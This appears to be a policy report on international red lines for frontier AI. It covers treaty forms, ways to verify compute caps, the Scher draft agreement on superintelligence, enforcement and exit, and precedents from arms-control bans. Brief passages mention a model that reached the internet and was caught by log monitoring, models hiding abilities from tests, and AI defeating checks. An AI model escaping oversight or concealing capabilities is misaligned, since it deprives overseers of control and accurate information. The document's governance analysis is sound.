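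An agreement among a few states has a better chance of stopping a race if it includes the states that are racing. Frontier AI needs huge data centres and scarce expertise, so the United States and China matter far more than most other countries. An agreement between them could achieve more than a treaty signed by 150 states without them. But such an agreement would leave out most of the people affected, and an outsider could catch up. President Emmanuel Macron of France has suggested making acceptance of common safety principles a condition of market access, which would put pressure on companies outside the group.

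A framework treaty begins with general duties and a procedure for adding specific limits. The OECD essay mentions it as one possible form for red lines. It suits subjects where states agree on the broad danger but not on the definitions. However, governments may claim success after signing the general part and never add the limits. In the two-developer game, a treaty without limits or penalties would not change any of the payoffs.

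These options can support one another. A small group including the United States and China could agree on one or two limits and write them into national law, using shared technical tests. A framework treaty could then bring in other countries. This would be less satisfying than a worldwide ban by a fixed date, but not every improvement would have to wait for the slowest negotiation.

### What the disagreements are about

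Some of the disputes are about facts, such as how likely a loss of control is, whether six more months of research would make the next model safer, and how far the United States is ahead of China. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, but governments may have to act before they have it. The choice between penalties and assurance is also partly factual, because it depends on what a developer would really gain by racing alone.

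People can also agree on every probability and still want different rules. The physicist Arthur Compton, speaking of the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position. Somebody who holds it would accept a Chinese lead to avoid even a small risk of extinction, while somebody who puts national freedom first might take the risk. People disagree in the same way about the value of open access to AI and the right of companies to decide for others. Goldberg reports that governments in richer and poorer countries also perceive the risks differently. That difference probably involves both evidence and priorities.

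Other objections concern political feasibility. Spielkamp's complaint about slow treaties would be much weaker if negotiations took six months, and Trump's would be weaker if he trusted China to comply. Neither objection shows that a binding limit would be undesirable if states could agree on one. But an unenforced treaty could be worse than none for a state that obeyed it while its rival raced. In the two-developer game, a developer in that position gets 0 instead of 1.

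## Could compliance be checked and enforced?

Governments are unlikely to accept binding limits unless they can find out whether others obey them. The evidence they would need depends on the kind of red line.

Investigators would rely on incident reports, purchase records and complaints to check compliance with a limit on how AI is used, such as a ban on AI-run mass surveillance. This evidence usually arrives after the harm, and a government that breaks the rule in secret will not report the violation.

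To check compliance with a limit on behaviour, investigators would need logs of what AI systems did and software that searches them for forbidden actions. Such monitoring alerted OpenAI to the model that reached the internet in September 2026. But a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can switch logging off.

Inspectors would check a limit on capability using tests and records of how the developer trained the model. Tests can miss an ability, especially if the model hides it, so the records are a useful second source. Inspectors can also measure training compute without reading anyone's conversations. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than forbidden work by an existing one. Most research on verification therefore concerns chips and training runs.

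### Five tools

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into two parts. Inspectors must check that owners are using their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody has undeclared chips elsewhere. A company could pass every check at its known data centre and train a forbidden model at a hidden one. No single tool does both jobs well:

| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
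|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Chips sold before the register began, and what any chip is doing | In part, for US export controls |
| Accounting for training compute | Large runs at declared sites that the owner concealed or understated | Hidden sites and small runs | Mostly as research |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips and false inventories | Sites that nobody suspects | No international inspectorate for AI |
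| Outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Models the developer withholds, and abilities a model hides | Yes, mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Protected whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Small, loyal teams | Some national protection |

### Finding the chips

A register of AI chips is feasible because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count new chips as they leave.

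Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI had matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large facilities.

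Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A facility of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

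The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But owners can make the search harder by hiding their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips themselves because they think rogue data centres are very hard to find.

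Some chip tracking already exists. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

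Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's total. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks by law, was still a bill in mid-November, according to t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026).

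A location check cannot show who is using a chip, because customers can rent computing power from another country. The Commerce Department announced a rule on this remote access on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. China would probably want to inspect any American location tool, or help design it, before relying on it as an international register. Its cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

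### Measuring what the chips do

Accounting for compute works somewhat like a financial audit. The owner of a data centre declares every large job and keeps the code, the data and snapshots of the model at different stages of training. Inspectors then rerun a few segments on computers that both sides trust to check that the results match. Power meters or other sensors estimate how much work the chips did. If the declared jobs add up to less than this estimate, the owner has not declared all the work.

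The estimate must be very accurate to catch a run just above a low cap. An H100 chip can carry out about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of these chips ran at half that speed for 30 days, they could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would be only 4% of that, so a 4% error in the inspectors' estimate could hide it. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's efficiency among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

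Chips could also record their own activity. This might eventually give the most precise evidence, but a state would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress since then.

A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables. The chips could then run a finished model but could not be used for training, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. The method would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

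### Inspectors, evaluators and insiders

An inspector inside a building can easily tell whether it is a data centre, but cannot see what the chips are calculating. Inspections therefore work best alongside a register and compute accounting. Inspectors also need leads on where to look, because nobody can search every warehouse in a large country.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute already examine some frontier models. Under an international agreement, however, a foreign evaluator might also be a spy. Scher and colleagues propose letting officials of a central body test models at monitored sites while preventing other governments from obtaining the models.

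Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them nearly ready to use, along with staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, but the effectiveness of all three is uncertain. A secret project is more likely to be reported if more people work on it. If each of 200 members independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. For a team of 20, it is about 18%. A government that selects loyal staff and threatens their families could substantially lower both figures.

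The EU protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, and California protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. Neither law would do much to protect an engineer in a secret military project abroad. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void any contract that forbids them to report a violation. They leave out cash rewards, which could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

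### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft of November 2025 combines all five tools. It measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing speed of one H100, and sets four main limits:

| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
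| Any training run | 10^22 operations | The developer must report it in advance and get approval |
| Owning a cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

The cap on new training is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By 2025, developers had already trained many models above the cap, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The draft would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

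The United States and China would make up an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register, monitor chips and propose changes to the limits. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

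A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would submit its code and data for review and could use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities.

If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation. The draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence agencies, which would continue their own investigations.

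Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not accept it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

### How long would a small cluster need?

The largest cluster an owner could keep off the register has 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the useful speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, the cluster does about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, the cap on further training in 73 days, and the cap of 10^24 operations on new training in two years.

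These figures assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the cluster would need four years to reach the cap on new training. The 16-chip limit would therefore slow a violator considerably, but only if inspectors could find larger clusters.

Other proposals set higher caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10^25 operations and two at 10^27. At the same assumed speed, clusters would need the following times to reach each cap:

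| Chips (H100s) | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the draft treaty's compute cap in 12 days but would need 32 years to exceed a cap of 10^27. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits much more powerful models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. They concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and their appendix allows two years to register the smallest clusters, instead of the 120 days in the treaty text.

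### Why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls to a third each year, a rate they take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a run three years from now would achieve as much as one 27 times as large today. A permitted run of 10^24 operations would then be equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10^25 today, well above the EU's threshold.

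The small cluster also becomes more dangerous. The 16 chips that now take two years to train a model at the cap would train an equally capable one in 27 days. To keep the two-year delay, regulators would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to about 0.6, which means registering every H100.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That range implies a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Over three years, the gain would be about 6 to 147 times, and the small cluster would need four months at the slowest rate or five days at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, with a gain of about 7.2 times.

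Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. This is probably the most intrusive part of their plan and the hardest to verify. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But developing a new idea might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and an outright ban would also prevent research that many people consider harmless.

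Distillation is another way around a cap. A developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers and gets some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. The draft counts the operations that adjust a model's parameters, so it appears to exclude the compute used to generate the answers. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 operations and could refuse it, but nobody would check smaller runs.

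Distributed training combines chips in several places. Eight clusters of 16 chips, costing about $4 million in total, could reach the draft's cap in three months if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster even if they are in different cities, so training this way without registration would be illegal. It would still be hard to detect, because each site would look like an ordinary server room.

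No cap on new training can solve the problem posed by existing open-weight models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that people will continue to use these published models, and limit only how much further anyone may train them. That limit comes too late if a model already has a dangerous ability or needs only a little more training to acquire it.

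### Punishing violations

Governments can enforce an agreement only if it contains duties that someone can break. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies a test from US reviews of foreign investment, which requires a deal's terms to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The White House Accord fails this test because the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls.

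A government can enforce a treaty against its own companies with fines, licences or criminal law. Enforcing it against another state is harder. Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

Cutting off chip exports would hurt most countries, since very few can make advanced chips. It would be less effective against China, which already faces American export controls and has a growing chip industry. Smuggling weakens these controls further. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s in total.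 Even 100,000 H100s in one place could exceed their training cap in three hours.

The United States depends on foreign suppliers too, including TSMC, ASML and South Korean memory makers. Their governments could in principle punish a US violation, but Taiwan and South Korea would be reluctant to because they rely on American military support.

Restricting market access works best against companies that want to sell their models. The EU can already order a company to withdraw a model from its market, and a group of countries could coordinate such orders. These orders would probably do less to stop a secret military project, which has no customers.

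If the United States or China broke the draft agreement, the Executive Council could probably do little, because it acts by consensus and the accused country would have a vote. The draft would still let any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, and the Council would review them afterwards. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence, though many international lawyers would reject that argument unless an armed attack was imminent.

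Threatening such a strike might deter a small state. Against a nuclear power, the threat would either not be believed or risk a war, and the target would be unlikely to keep the draft's promise not to retaliate. Finke assumes that major powers would obey mainly to protect their reputations. States could also hold keys to one another's chips, so that each could shut down a violator's data centres. But a government that worries about a back door in location software would be very unlikely to accept a foreign off switch in its military computers.

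If a major power violates the agreement, the most realistic response is for its rivals to stop complying too. Early detection makes joining less risky, because a state that learns of cheating within weeks can resume its own work before it falls far behind.

### Ending or leaving an agreement

Finke's July 2026 paper distinguishes two kinds of exit. The parties may relax or end the limits because the limits have achieved their purpose, or one state may leave before then. A good agreement should make the first more likely and the second less likely.

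Governments might use several signs to decide when to raise a compute cap. Finke rates them as follows:

| Reason for relaxing or leaving | Does it track the real danger? | Is it easy to verify? | Does it preserve national freedom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |
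| States have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| A state invokes extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

Each option has a weakness. Progress in safety is the best measure of danger, but experts disagree on how much is enough. An absence of incidents would be easier to confirm, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record with limited AI would not prove that more powerful AI was safe.

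Finke would therefore give the new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member states would have to accept them. If the members had not agreed by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This design favours the member least worried about AI, because that member can refuse to agree and wait for the limits to expire. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date and lets the United States or China veto any permanent change to the caps, so it favours the more cautious of the two. Which rule a government prefers will probably depend on whether it fears a dangerous model more than a permanent ban.

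The proposals also differ on how a single state could leave. Finke proposes a notice period of four months, which is shorter than those in most of the 86 treaties in a study the paper cites. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Even then, international law allows a state to leave if all the others consent or, in rare cases, if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw.

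Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A state that left in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to surrender the chips it needed, but its refusal would at least give other members a clear warning.

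### How much doubt can governments accept?

Supporters of verification believe inspectors can check enough to make an agreement worthwhile. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can confirm. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could help the United States and China cooperate on a wider range of risks. Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, three using technology and three using people, and offer a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect cheats to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

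Several methods together can be much more effective than one. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that all three would fail would be one in eight. Real methods are not fully independent, because a state that keeps its staff silent defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* is more sceptical, arguing that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Closer monitoring exposes commercial and military secrets, so states restrict inspectors' access. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home use to demand closer monitoring. AI may intensify this cycle, since better analysis helps inspectors both find violations and infer secrets from the same data.

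According to the article, the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban in 1963, while the Soviet Union offered three. No expert could say which number was right, because each reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate. Supporters say cryptography could let a chip prove what it had computed without revealing the model or the data. That would make it easier to prove compliance while keeping secrets, but nobody has yet shown that such a system can withstand a state determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

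In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, policy analysts Fist and Khan and their colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worth the downsides, but they still want governments to develop verification technology faster. This is sensible even for a government that opposes limits today, because the technology takes years to build and a crisis might change that government's mind within weeks.

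The sceptics' case is strongest against low caps, which require inspectors to find small clusters in a large and secretive country. It is weaker against an agreement that covers only the largest training runs, since their data centres are difficult to hide. War on the Rocks describes a more modest bargain as plausible, with the United States and China declaring large runs in advance but accepting no cap. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. The bargain would appeal to both only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent, because a leader that expected this would not want to give its rival time to respond.

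## What do earlier international bans show?

States have sometimes banned a technology without any reliable way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, secretly broke it for years. Other bans have worked much better. Five agreements on very different technologies give some idea why:

| Agreement | How clear is the ban? | Usefulness to major powers | Verification | Who stayed outside | What happened |
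|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Clear | Very high; five states kept their weapons | International inspectors | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan | Nine states have nuclear weapons today |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Depends on purpose | Low for the US, high for Soviet leaders | None | Israel and Egypt, among others | A huge secret Soviet programme |
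| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Clear list of chemicals | High commercially, until substitutes appeared | National reports and air measurements | Nobody, in the end | Production almost ended |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Clear but narrow | Low | None | 17 of the parent treaty's 128 parties, and states outside it | No widespread use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Depends on purpose, with lists of chemicals | Falling | International inspectors | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Declared stockpiles gone, but Syria used chemical weapons |

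### Why some bans worked better

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, and forbids every other member to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. According to Finke, no international body had ever gained so much control through a voluntary agreement. Finke thinks states accepted it because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war.

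At first the inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme until the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then developed stronger inspection powers, but they apply only to states that accept them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has its weapons.

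Even so, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. The treaty is not the only cause, because American security guarantees also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. The division between the five and everyone else still causes resentment. Renata Dwan, who helped to negotiate a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, told Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected talk of AI safety of being another way to deny them a powerful technology.

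The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. President Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. Soviet leaders disagreed and expanded their programme after signing the convention, hiding much of it in a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

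In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the size of the programme mainly from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards, which supports the case for protecting whistleblowers under an AI agreement. But the defectors came forward more than a decade after the violations began. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

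The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate that visits commercial factories as well as military sites. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Any member may demand a challenge inspection on another's territory, but none has done so. This is a discouraging precedent for the draft agreement on superintelligence, which also provides for such inspections.

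The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in old refrigerators. Companies found substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries with the costs, and members restricted trade with non-members. In the two-developer game's terms, these measures changed the payoffs until joining was better than staying out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect and trace these emissions because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but air sampling can't detect a secretly trained AI model.

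The laser protocol is the clearest example of a ban that came before wide use. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle temporarily. States gave up very little, so the protocol's success is weak evidence that they would renounce a technology they consider decisive.

Five well-known cases are not enough to isolate what makes a ban succeed. But the chemical weapons ban also relies on a definition that depends on purpose, and it has worked better than the biological weapons ban, so an unclear definition was not the biological ban's main problem. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological ban because it valued these weapons differently from the United States, which considered them nearly useless.

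### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest precedent for AI red lines, the effort to restrict weapons that choose their own targets, is still unfinished. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked whether such weapons could comply with the laws of war. The discussion moved in 2014 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that includes the laser protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

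The parties created a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or guidelines. That year the US State Department said it was "not the right time" to start negotiating binding rules, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

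The group met formally for 30 days over three years. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026. On the same day, Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had raised doubts about whether it could. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The group had provisionally agreed on similar wording by December 2025, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

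A system is not autonomous under this definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time. For example, a drone is autonomous if its pilot sends it to patrol an area and attack any tank it finds, but not if the pilot picks out a tank and orders the strike.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 based on the conference documents, describes the other elements. Under them, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' excessive trust in the machine. People remain responsible for what the weapons do.

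Delegates made concessions to reach consensus. Belgium had warned them against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had welcomed the draft for capturing much of the discussion, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

After the final session, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Brazil listed what had been removed, including the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable and for people to be able to trace how they were used. France was more satisfied and thought the text still contained clear prohibitions. The Red Cross later sided with the critics, saying that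 the group had restated general principles but failed to agree on what to ban.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. This approach would leave room for existing defences. Some warships already carry fully autonomous anti-missile systems, although nobody is known to have used fully autonomous weapons against people, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Activists say combatants in a few conflict zones have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV).

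### The November 2026 review conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the CCW's review conference in Geneva on 16–21 November. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to negotiate.

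The proposals for the experts' next mandate differed on almost everything:

| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
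| Draft mandate in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The decision omits the word "negotiate". The experts will write an instrument on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. They start on 1 March 2027 and must again work by consensus.

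Press accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. In the Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists accuse both Russia and the United States, but advocacy groups attribute the week's obstruction "largely" to Russia.

These accounts are compatible with what the states said and how they voted. The United States argued in a 4 November working paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that armies could adopt and update a non-binding text faster. Russia had said in September that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further prohibitions. Both voted against the October resolution, as did Israel, Belarus and North Korea, while China abstained.

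The emphasis on Russia may come from a separate dispute over procedure. The conference could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. A United Nations transcript shows that in September Russia made its approval of the preparatory meeting's rules conditional on observers avoiding "accusatory, politicized statements". The final document does not name the states that objected in November, and many discussions excluded observers, so the public record does not show who blocked which sentence.

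A few other states hesitated but did not reject a treaty. India wanted more time for structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore argued that a premature treaty would have little effect if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The mandate does go further than the last one, as Nakamitsu said, because the experts must now write the instrument itself rather than its elements. But the states that oppose binding rules can also block a recommendation in 2028, and the mandate gives them no new reason to change their minds.

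### Leaving the consensus forum

Campaigners can point to two treaties that avoided this problem. In May 1996 the CCW's parties amended their protocol on mines. The CCW's *Final document* describes the protocol as covering "prohibitions or restrictions" rather than a total ban. That October, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, 14 months after the invitation.

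Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after states in the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. The process began in February 2007 and ended with a conference in Dublin on 19–30 May 2008, according to the Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Final Document* (2008). The rules at Oslo and Dublin allowed a two-thirds vote if states could not reach general agreement, so no single state had a veto.

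The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine ban nor the cluster munitions ban. Even so, members of the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The ban also made landmines less acceptable, but the United States still sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Their departure suggests that a ban is fragile when a member has a dangerous neighbour that hasn't joined. But they gave public notice under the treaty's rules rather than violating it, and about 160 members remain, most of which do not face the same threat.

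Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as another place to negotiate on autonomous weapons, according to another Anews report. But South Africa, which supports binding negotiations, warned in September that moving them to several forums could deepen divisions. A treaty among the 163 supporters could stop many armies from buying such weapons, but it would not bind the United States or Russia, which are developing them.

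A ban without the great powers is less promising for frontier AI than it was for landmines. Dozens of armies used or stored landmines, so each country that joined the ban made some difference. A capability red line without the United States and China would not cover most frontier developers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of the banned weapons was as generally useful as AI. An army that gives up blinding lasers loses one weapon, but a country that gives up a powerful general-purpose model also loses help with programming, research and cybersecurity. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with another gas, but an AI company may have no safer model with the same abilities.

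Defenders of the comparison can reply that several treaties already govern technology with both peaceful and military uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right to civilian nuclear power. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows factories to make thiodiglycol, which is used in both some inks and the production of mustard gas, as long as they declare larger quantities and accept inspections. Governments could similarly allow an AI model to be used for medicine but not for weapons.

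This reply works well for limits on use but is weaker for limits on capability, because a factory must divert its chemicals to make a weapon, while a model can help a doctor in one conversation and a poisoner in the next without being changed. Even a complete inspection of the model would not reveal its next user's purpose.

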